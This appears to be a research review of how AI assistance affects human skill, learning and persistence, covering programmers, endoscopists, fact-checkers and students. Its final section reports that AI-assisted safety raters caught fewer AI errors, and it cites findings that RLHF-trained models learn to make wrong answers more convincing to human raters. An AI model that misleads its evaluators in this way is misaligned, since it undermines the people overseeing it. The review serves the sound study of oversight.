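An AI assistant could leave evaluators to draw the final conclusion themselves. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people to make nutrition decisions with simulated AI advice. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions but did not learn, even if they had to make their own choice first. Those who saw only the explanation, and had to draw the conclusion themselves, also made better decisions, and they did learn. This fits with Jain and colleagues' finding at Google DeepMind that showing raters evidence but no verdict helped them and did not lead them to over-rely on the AI, although that team didn't test whether raters learned from it.

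Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive explanations, which explain why the AI's answer differs from the one a person would probably give. For example, a fact-checker might read that a date looks right because it appears in a reliable source, but that the source gives it for a different event. In their experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved later independent decisions more than ordinary explanations, which only give reasons for the AI's answer. Decisions made with the AI were no less accurate. The courses on AI-generated faces seem to have worked for a similar reason, because they addressed a mistake that most people were already making.

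Onboarding, or training people before they start working with an AI, usually has a different aim. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people simple rules about when an AI tends to be right or wrong, and then measured assisted accuracy, which is how accurate the person and the AI were together. An evaluator may learn from such a course to distrust an assistant's arithmetic without getting better at arithmetic.

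None of these three experiments trained professional raters of AI outputs and tested them on new outputs months later. A contrastive tutor would also be hard to build for the most difficult evaluation work, because the tutor needs both the right answer and the mistake a person is likely to make. Developers have that information only for questions experts have already settled.

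## Programmers and endoscopists tested without their AI

Most AI assistants are built to get work done, and any learning is a side effect. A newcomer who finishes tasks with an assistant may never acquire the skill that doing them alone would have built, and an expert who stops using a skill may lose it. People often call both deskilling, but only the second is a decline in the same person's skill over time, so the two need different tests.

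The best-known study of each kind is about work that resembles evaluation, because programmers have to find mistakes in code and endoscopists have to spot growths that are easy to overlook.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones.

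Everyone could read instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the programmers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%. Either is a large difference after about half an hour of work, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01).

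The assistant did not clearly save time either. The AI group finished slightly sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee. A programmer who expected to use Trio for the next year might have asked more questions and learned more. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later.

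In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25% in the second. Shen and Tamkin eventually switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Anyone who measures unaided accuracy online should expect the same problem.

### What the errors taught

Someone who supervises AI-written code needs to work out what it will do before it runs, notice and explain errors, and judge whether its design suits the library, but rarely needs to remember exact syntax. Shen and Tamkin therefore tested code reading, debugging and concepts, and left code writing out of the quiz. The gap between the groups was largest for debugging and smallest for code reading. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, and the quiz had only 14 questions across the three skills, so the ranking is less certain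 than the overall result.

It does fit what happened during the tasks. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Only two of the 12 people who finished both tasks without errors worked without AI.

Many of the errors were typing mistakes, but fixing some required understanding how Trio works. In this style of programming, calling a function may only prepare it to run, and the programmer has to add "await" to run it. Anyone who forgets sees a warning that part of the program was never awaited, and has to find out what that means. The assistant's code already had "await" in the right place, so its users could finish the task without learning what it was for, and might not notice if another AI left it out.

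Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by solving such errors on their own. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because they did not vary the number of errors people encountered.

### Good and bad ways to use an assistant

After watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 assistant users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
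|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Took the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

This table is a weak basis for advice because the 86% comes from two people, and everyone chose their own way of working. Programmers who learn quickly or find the subject interesting are probably more likely to ask how something works. Those who are lost are more likely to ask for one fix after another, which may be why the group that worked this way was both the slowest and the lowest scoring. Researchers would have to assign the habits at random to find out whether the habits themselves matter.

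The table also provides no evidence that the better habits led to higher scores than working without the assistant. The 12 people in the three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, almost the same as the programmers who had no assistant. If these 12 were more motivated or more able than average, they might have scored even higher without the assistant.

Participants who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, which is evidence against simply making people work harder.

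Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from coding agents, which write and run whole programs with little human involvement. A chat assistant at least makes its user think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin did not test this prediction, but many programmers now work with agents.

### Giving up sooner

Evaluators also need to keep going when a problem is hard. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, that tested whether a few minutes of AI help makes people less willing to keep going.

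In the first, adults solved 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solutions and would give them on request. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat a skipped problem as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

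This comparison was biased against the AI group. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that standard by asking it for answers. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained but only 75% of the control group, so the control group had lost more of its weaker members.

To correct this, the second experiment gave everyone a short test without help at the start and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in accuracy shrank from 16 points to 6 (71% compared with 77%). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10% compared with 7%) was not. The evidence that brief AI help lowers later accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up. Liu and colleagues report similar results from the third experiment, on reading comprehension.

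They also asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used the assistant:

| Group | Share of AI group | Solved alone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use the assistant | 12% | 89% |
| Control group, never offered it | – | 77% |

The third row shows why this isn't strong evidence that asking for answers lowers scores. People who ignored the assistant got almost the same practice as the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. Unless this was chance, they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers scored 12 points below the control group, and the same kind of difference could explain much of that too. All the groups did about equally well on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems, which could hardly show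 who would cope with harder ones.

The participants already knew how to do fractions and can't have forgotten in ten minutes. Like Bastani's pupils with the open chatbot, those who asked for answers probably missed practice that the control group got. Liu and colleagues suggest that they had also come to expect immediate answers. Some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and that annoyance would wear off.

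### Games in which nobody got worse

Other short experiments have found no such harm. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (2024), Karny and colleagues gave people AI help at different stages of a decision-making game. People played better while they had the help, and they played no worse after it was removed.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* used the disc game Othello and also found that AI help made no reliable difference once it ended. In the first puzzle, 111 people had an assistant and 100 did not. Everyone then played two more puzzles alone, and those who had been helped finished with an average of 0.25 more of the 64 discs (95% confidence interval −0.58 to +1.09). Any harm from the earlier help was therefore probably no more than about half a disc. But the people who had been helped rated their success in these later puzzles more highly than the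 others did, so evaluators' own sense of progress may be unreliable.

The results may differ from those of the fractions experiments because of how much people would have learned alone. Liu and colleagues' control group practised on a series of related problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. A beginner probably learns very little from playing one Othello puzzle alone, so those who had help missed little. If this is right, an assistant does most harm to trainees who would otherwise be getting good practice.

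### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

These experiments were too short to show whether experts lose skills they already have. Colonoscopy is a better test, because some hospitals have recorded their doctors' results for years and introduced AI on a specific date.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

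Four Polish centres installed such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations from the three months before installation with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while doctors were getting used to the system. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years in practice.

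| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one more patient out of every 17.

The last two rows also show why a Tool-Removal Cost can mislead. In the months after installation, doctors did no better with the AI than they had before it arrived. The AI still appeared to help, because they found adenomas in about three percentage points more examinations with it on than with it off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the value of AI by comparing it with doctors whom the AI had already made worse.

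Doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was helping them search. If the doctors kept that habit on days without AI, they were paying less attention to the task, which they might correct much faster than they could relearn a forgotten skill.

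### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time, and a lot changed between these two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

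Doctors under pressure may hurry and miss more, but the doctors in this study had also stopped doing screening examinations, so it's not clear that they were busier overall. Data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, when most of the searching takes place, would have helped to settle this, but Budzyń and colleagues did not have it.

The patients may also have differed. Those examined after AI arrived were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers did not know the reason for more than a third of the colonoscopies, and people from a waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

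The detection rate with AI on is another reason to suspect that the later patients were different. In an earlier randomised trial, the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, it should have raised the rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the rate was 25.3%. The AI may have helped less in ordinary practice than in the trial, or the doctors may have become careless even while using it. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen whether the AI was on or off.

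The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell the most. Unusually good results tend to slip back towards the average even if nothing changes, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened here. The study had no comparable centres without AI to show how much detection would have fallen anyway.

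### Norway and Japan find no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

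| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The researchers had expected the doctors to learn lasting skills from using AI. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it, but once it was removed they did about as well as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance hardly changed at any stage.

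This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

The results also depend on what each study measured. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the missed adenomas were probably mostly small or less dangerous. A Norwegian doctor who began to overlook polyps under 5 mm would have kept the same score.

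Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up. Doctors may search less carefully only while they are used to having AI's help, and recover once they stop using it altogether.

A study from Japan makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a centre with AI in half of its examination rooms, so they too kept switching between working with and without it. Their detection rate without AI did not decline over three years. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre had AI continued to improve when working without it, and the others showed no significant change.

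The Japanese doctors had three years to improve through ordinary experience, and no group worked entirely without AI. The researchers matched patients from rooms with and without AI on their recorded characteristics, but the matched patients were still not fully alike. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura argues that AI would make little difference to finding such large growths, and that unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely cause of the gap.

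So the Polish result remains a warning that later studies have not confirmed. In a published reply to their critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials. A good trial would randomly choose which centres get AI first and measure every doctor's unaided detection throughout.

### Skills that fade over years

A few months may be too short for experts to forget much. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. The study covered a single group, but the loss is easier to attribute to the tool because the accountants had once done those tasks themselves.

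Aviation has faced this problem for longer, and some skills seem more at risk than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. These mental tasks are closer to an evaluator's work than controlling the aircraft by hand is. But the researchers had not tested the same pilots years earlier, so they could not measure how much each skill had faded.

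Hand-flying skills may also decline. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared 126 airline pilots and found that those on long-haul routes, who make far fewer landings, flew a manual approach less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This suggests that regular practice helps, but the study compared pilots in different jobs. Neither study randomly assigned some pilots to scheduled practice without automation, so neither shows whether such practice preserves the skill.

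Doctors have proposed the same remedy. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares its title with the Polish study, recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They also argue that some loss of skill may be acceptable if AI reliably finds polyps, because doctors can then give more attention to viewing the whole bowel and judging which growths matter. That argument applies less well to evaluators whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because they need the skill that the AI has taken over.

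The letter cites no trial of practising with AI switched off, and Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, switching the AI off on some days was not enough to prevent it.

Part of the problem may be that unaided work gives doctors little feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of the mistake. Practice might work better if doctors first searched a recorded examination alone and then saw what other experts and the AI had found. An AI developer could train its evaluators the same way, using outputs with reference answers.

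## A month of checking news with an AI

Judging whether a news item is genuine is similar to an AI evaluator's daily work. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge news items with a chatbot's help over four weeks, and tested them without it at every session.

The participants, from the United States and Britain, completed three 40-minute sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated with AI. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web, presented evidence and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After up to nine exchanges they judged the item again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

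| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, with the chatbot's help and just before it | +21.3 points |
| New items, alone, before using the chatbot: week 4 and week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |
| New items, alone, after using the chatbot: week 4 and week 0 | −15.3 points |

Rani and colleagues' summary gives the first and last figures as 21% and 15.3%, but both are percentage points. A fall of 15.3 points would take someone from 60% to about 45%, whereas a relative fall of 15.3% would take them to about 51%.

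The 15.3-point fall is also measured from a test that people took after talking to the chatbot in week 0, so it doesn't show how they compared with their ability before they had ever used it. Scores on the test at the start of each session, which in week 0 came before the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). The study therefore gives no sign that people learned to spot fakes, and only weak evidence that they were worse at it at the start of the last session than at the start of the first.

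The chatbot also had an unusually good record because the researchers started with 55 items and removed the six that their system misjudged. People who began with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and they were always right to do so. The study therefore cannot show how many of an AI's mistakes its users would have caught.

### What a group without AI would have shown

Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same task for a month without the chatbot, and they acknowledge that such a group would have helped to explain the decline. People doing a task for the third time may be bored, and the final test came at the end of a long session. The 49 items were also split across the three sessions, so the last ones may have been harder. Any of these could have lowered scores without AI. Trattner also criticises the lack of a second group, without which the study can't measure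 an Epistemic Transfer Effect.

Drop-out can't have caused the fall, because the researchers compared the same 67 people throughout. The other 38 of the 105 they recruited had left or failed attention checks. It also seems unlikely that people only became more inclined to answer "real". Accuracy on fabricated items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, but accuracy on real items hardly changed. It should have risen too, unless people were already getting nearly all the real items right.

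Rani and colleagues suggest that people grew dependent on the chatbot or tired within each session, and partly recovered before the next. The conversations offer some evidence of dependence, since expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. But people may also have agreed more often because they had learned that the chatbot was usually right.

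Participants' own accounts are a poor guide to what they learned. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the AI, often believing that it had taught them something. Another participant wrote that the chatbot had checked the sources "for me, so I was fairly passive". The researchers quote this person as an example both of growing sceptical of AI and of growing dependent on it, so the two types are evidently not very distinct.

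They also looked for conversational habits that correlated with better judgment afterwards. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the conversation but better on new ones later. This fits the idea that harder practice teaches more. However, they examined about 20 habits at three points, so a few correlations of this size would turn up by chance.

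### Two larger experiments with comparison groups

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested guiding questions directly. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. One showed Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky, but the caption identified Zelensky as New Zealand's prime minister. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive no correction, links to sources, a written explanation, or a chatbot that asked questions in five steps before giving its verdict.

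The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true claims from false ones, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. A week later, without help, the chatbot group had no advantage over people who had received no correction, though the initial benefit was so small that there was little to retain. In India, the chatbot group was also worse at judging claims the chatbot had never discussed. This may indicate harm, but the result comes from only one of the three countries.

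Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, found a much larger immediate benefit, and it disappeared too. Their 961 participants checked claims in one of four ways:

- Some explored evidence with an AI system that did not give a verdict.
- Some received the system's verdict with a summary of the evidence.
- Some searched for evidence themselves, with only advice on how to go about it.
- Some read unrelated news and checked nothing.

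Right afterwards, both AI groups were about one standard deviation ahead of the people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, on new claims and without the AI, they did no better than the news readers. The people who had searched for themselves kept a large advantage.

The researchers added the self-search group after randomly assigning people to the other three, so its members may have differed from the start. The comparison between the AI groups and the news readers is more reliable. It suggests that people gain little lasting skill from AI help, but not that the help damages the skill they already had. However, a single session can't rule out harm from a month of use.

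It is also surprising that people learned nothing lasting from evidence without a verdict, since people in Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment did learn when they had to draw the conclusion themselves. Leaving out the verdict may not be enough for people to learn if the AI still finds and organises the evidence, because that is much of the work of checking a claim.

### Why an accurate assistant might teach less

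One proposed explanation, from *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), is that people retain a rule for judging evidence mainly through the checks they make themselves, and that they check less when the assistant seems infallible. People could therefore learn less from a very accurate assistant than from one known to make mistakes.

The theory covers practice in which a learner sees a claim, the evidence for it and an assistant's verdict, then gives an answer. The learner always receives a correct explanation from another source afterward. Trattner defines a check as an attempt to apply the relevant rule before reading that explanation. A failed attempt counts, but copying the right answer does not.

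Suppose the claim is that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, and the only trial was in trained athletes. The assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. Trattner calls the learner's task copyable if it asks only whether the evidence supports the claim, because the learner can repeat the assistant's verdict without reading about the trial.

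A check-requiring task cannot be completed that way. The learner might have to say which of these changes to the trial would change the verdict, assuming its findings stayed the same:

- The participants were adults who don't exercise regularly.
- The participants were younger trained athletes.
- The trial lasted ten weeks instead of eight.
- The researchers measured performance by cycling instead of running.

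Only the first change makes the trial relevant to the people in the claim. To see this, the learner has to apply the rule that a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. The same rule applies to claims on other subjects, such as a reading app tested on children but advertised to adults. A trainer of AI evaluators could use the same format to ask which change to a source would make a chatbot's answer wrong.

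### From trust to checking

Trattner assumes that people combine what they were told about the assistant with what they have seen it do. Let ρ₀ be its stated reliability, n the number of verdicts a person has seen, and m the number that proved right. The statement carries as much weight as κ verdicts:

> perceived reliability: ρ̂ = (κρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

If a person is told that the AI's reliability is 0.9 and gives that figure as much weight as ten verdicts, then seeing twenty correct verdicts raises their estimate to (10 × 0.9 + 20) ÷ (10 + 20) = 29/30, or about 0.97. If two of the twenty had been wrong, the estimate would have stayed at 27/30, or 0.9. A warning about errors therefore has less effect when the person goes on to see no errors.

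Perceived reliability then affects the probability q that the person checks the evidence:

> probability of checking: q = T + (1 − T) × h(ρ̂; c, ℓ)

T is 1 for a check-requiring task and 0 for a copyable one. The function h gives a number between 0 and 1. It falls as the assistant seems more reliable or as checking takes more effort (ℓ), and it rises with the person's confidence in their own ability to evaluate evidence (c). Trattner doesn't specify its exact form. As an invented example, suppose twenty correct verdicts raise the assistant's perceived reliability from 0.9 to 0.97, and h falls from 0.30 to 0.15 as a result. On a copyable task, the person would go from checking 30% of claims to checking 15%. On a check-requiring task, they would check every claim (q = 1), however reliable the assistant seemed.

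In the strict version of the theory, every check strengthens a person's memory of the rule by the same amount, whatever prompted the check. Reading an explanation without having checked strengthens it much less. The memory fades between uses, but it lasts longer when checks are spread over several sessions than when the same number are done at once.

### Predictions and possible refutations

Each prediction concerns people's judgments months later, on new subjects and without the assistant.

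| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| With an assistant that is always right, check-requiring tasks teach more than copyable ones | No worthwhile gain |
| On copyable tasks, people learn more if told that the assistant sometimes errs, even if it never does | No worthwhile gain |
| On check-requiring tasks, being told this makes no difference | A difference larger than a margin set in advance |
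| On copyable tasks, an assistant that really errs teaches more than one that is only said to err | No worthwhile gain |
| Making a copyable task longer, without prompting more checks, teaches nothing extra | A difference larger than the margin |
| People improve only on the rules they practised, and don't start rejecting sound claims | Equal gains on other rules, or more rejection of sound claims |
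| A person's record of checks predicts their later mistakes, and knowing how they practised adds nothing | Knowing how they practised improves the prediction |

The second and third predictions together are the best test, because the verdicts and explanations are identical and only the warning and the task change. Under the nearest rival theory, doubt also makes people check more thoroughly or read explanations more closely, so a warning should help even when the task already requires a check.

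These results would be valid only if the warning made people think the assistant was less reliable, and if people doing tasks that required checking were not guessing.

Trattner has collected no data to test the theory, but has simulated a test 90 days after practice, using 1,000 sets of assumed values. In the typical simulation, tasks that required checking raised later accuracy by 5.8 points, an assistant that made errors raised it by 3.6, and one that was only described as making errors raised it by 2.4. Trattner stresses that these gains follow from the model's assumptions and "are no evidence that people learn as VLT says".

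The simulations are more useful for planning an experiment. Even if doubt doubled what people learned from each check and explanation, the warning would typically add only 0.9 points on tasks that require checking. A study would need about 530 people in each group to rule out a two-point difference and about 2,100 to rule out a one-point difference. A smaller study could easily fail to distinguish between the two theories.

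Rani and colleagues' results are what the theory would predict, since their chatbot was right about every item and people could simply accept its answer. But the experiment falls outside the theory because the explanations came from the chatbot itself. Most rating work also falls outside it, because nobody supplies the correct answer afterwards. The theory is about how to train evaluators, and Trattner leaves open whether daily work with an assistant weakens skills they already have.

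### Lessons that lasted a year

Teaching people rules for judging evidence can have lasting effects. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) tested lessons on judging claims about medical treatments, with no AI involved. The researchers randomly assigned 120 Ugandan primary schools either to teach the lessons or to carry on as usual. Children aged 10 to 12 had nine 80-minute lessons, with a comic-book story, exercises and class activities. They learned 12 ideas, including that one person's experience is a poor basis for a claim and that a fair comparison needs similar groups.

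Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, taught nine such ideas to parents of children the same age. They randomly assigned 675 parents to hear either the podcast or ordinary public health announcements over seven to ten weeks. In both trials, people took a multiple-choice test soon after the teaching and again a year later. The schools' teachers also took the children's test.

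| Group | Soon after: taught / not taught | One year later: taught / not taught | Adjusted lead, soon after / a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 62.4% / 43.1% | 68.7% / 53.0% | 20.0 / 16.7 points |
| Their teachers | 84.6% / 66.7% | 86.2% / 68.5% | 18.3 / 17.5 points |
| Parents (podcast) | 67.8% / 52.4% | 58.9% / 52.6% | 15.5 / 6.7 points |

After a year, 80.1% of the children who had taken the lessons passed the test, compared with 51.5% of the others. The children kept more than four-fifths of their initial lead, while the parents kept less than half of theirs.

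Semakula and colleagues suggest that the parents forgot more because they had not practised. The podcast took about an hour and a half and included no exercises, while the children had about 12 hours of lessons in which they answered questions, discussed examples and heard corrections. This fits Trattner's theory, but the two trials differed in many other ways. Semakula and colleagues also mention age, since adults may find it harder to give up old beliefs. But the teachers were adults too, and their lead hardly shrank, which is evidence against age as the main reason. Their lead may have lasted because they had attended a workshop and then had to explain the ideas to a class.

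The children's results have some weaknesses. In the schools with lessons, 62% of the children enrolled at the start took the later test, compared with 45% in the other schools. Under the researchers' most pessimistic assumption about the missing children, the lead would shrink to 6.4 points. Scores in the schools without lessons also rose by ten points over the year, and the researchers could not explain why. Having taken the same test before may have helped.

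A later trial with older pupils makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (2025) reports on 84 schools in Rwanda. In each school assigned to the course, one class had ten 40-minute lessons. A year later, 50.5% of those pupils passed the test, compared with 19.5% in the other schools.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Nsangi and colleagues asked children about the last treatment claim they had heard. Of those who had taken the lessons, 53.7% said they had thought about what the claim was based on, compared with 48.8% of those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. This may matter less for evaluators, who are prompted to judge every claim as part of their job, but they still have to recognise which rule applies.

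The lessons don't show that human teachers are better than AI at building this skill. Rani and colleagues' participants discussed only 12 news items with the chatbot over the month, far less practice than the children had. Short courses taught by people can also fail. An hour-long, in-person media-literacy class in India, cited by Jaidka and colleagues, did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. A fair comparison would give an AI tutor the same 12 hours, with the same rules and exercises that require a check, and would test everyone a year later.

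## Safety raters who caught fewer errors with AI help

An AI assistant can weaken human oversight without making the evaluators any less skilled. When Google DeepMind's fact-checkers saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning, their average score barely changed, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues, a team that Jain also led, have since found the same pattern across a much wider range of safety work.

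An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), found that training a model on human approval made its wrong answers more convincing, so people approved more of them. In the same year, OpenAI gave raters an AI critic, CriticGPT, which pointed out mistakes in code. According to Shi and colleagues, people did better with the critic than on their own, but no better than the critic alone. Later studies have examined more directly whether people with AI help catch anything the AI would have missed.

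### Candidate answers and subtasks

Shi and colleagues assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The team looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so that people would have mistakes to correct. Between July and August 2026, the team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on Prolific. Three people judged each item without AI, three others judged it with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human verdict.

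In the first kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three likely answers with a short argument for each, and the rater chose one. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in each, to discourage raters from just picking the one with the highest confidence.

In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions, answered each one several times, and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. When its confidence was high, it filled in the answer, which the rater could edit. The rater answered the remaining questions. The model then either split up whatever was still unresolved or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

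### A steady score with fewer corrections

On their own, Sonnet was 65.3% accurate and Gemini about 63.4%. The table splits the human scores by whether the model that provided each kind of help had answered the item correctly. The figures in the "AI right" column can be calculated from the other figures.

| Human verdicts | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
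| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 77.7% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 89.2% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The "AI wrong" column shows how often raters caught the AI's errors. That rate fell by more than a third with each kind of help, while overall accuracy fell by less than a point with one and rose by two points with the other.

To see how this can happen, let a be the share of items the AI gets right, q₁ the human accuracy on those items and q₀ the error-catching rate:

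> overall human accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀
>
> unaided: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%
>
> with candidate answers: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%

Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Unaided raters would correct about 127 of those mistakes, and raters with candidate answers would correct about 71. The second group would make up for most of this difference of 56 by giving about 48 more right answers on items Sonnet also got right, but those answers add nothing to oversight.

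Under this formula, the problem also gets harder to see as AI improves. If the same help had the same two effects alongside an AI that was right 90% of the time, overall human accuracy would rise by about five points. A developer who looked only at that figure would consider the assistant a success, although its users would still miss four out of five of the AI's errors.

The loss affected decisions about safety. When the robot's plan was detailed and dangerous, unaided raters gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. Raters given candidate answers therefore let through nearly twice as many dangerous plans as unaided raters. But they judged safe plans more accurately, so an average over both kinds of plan would hide some of the harm.

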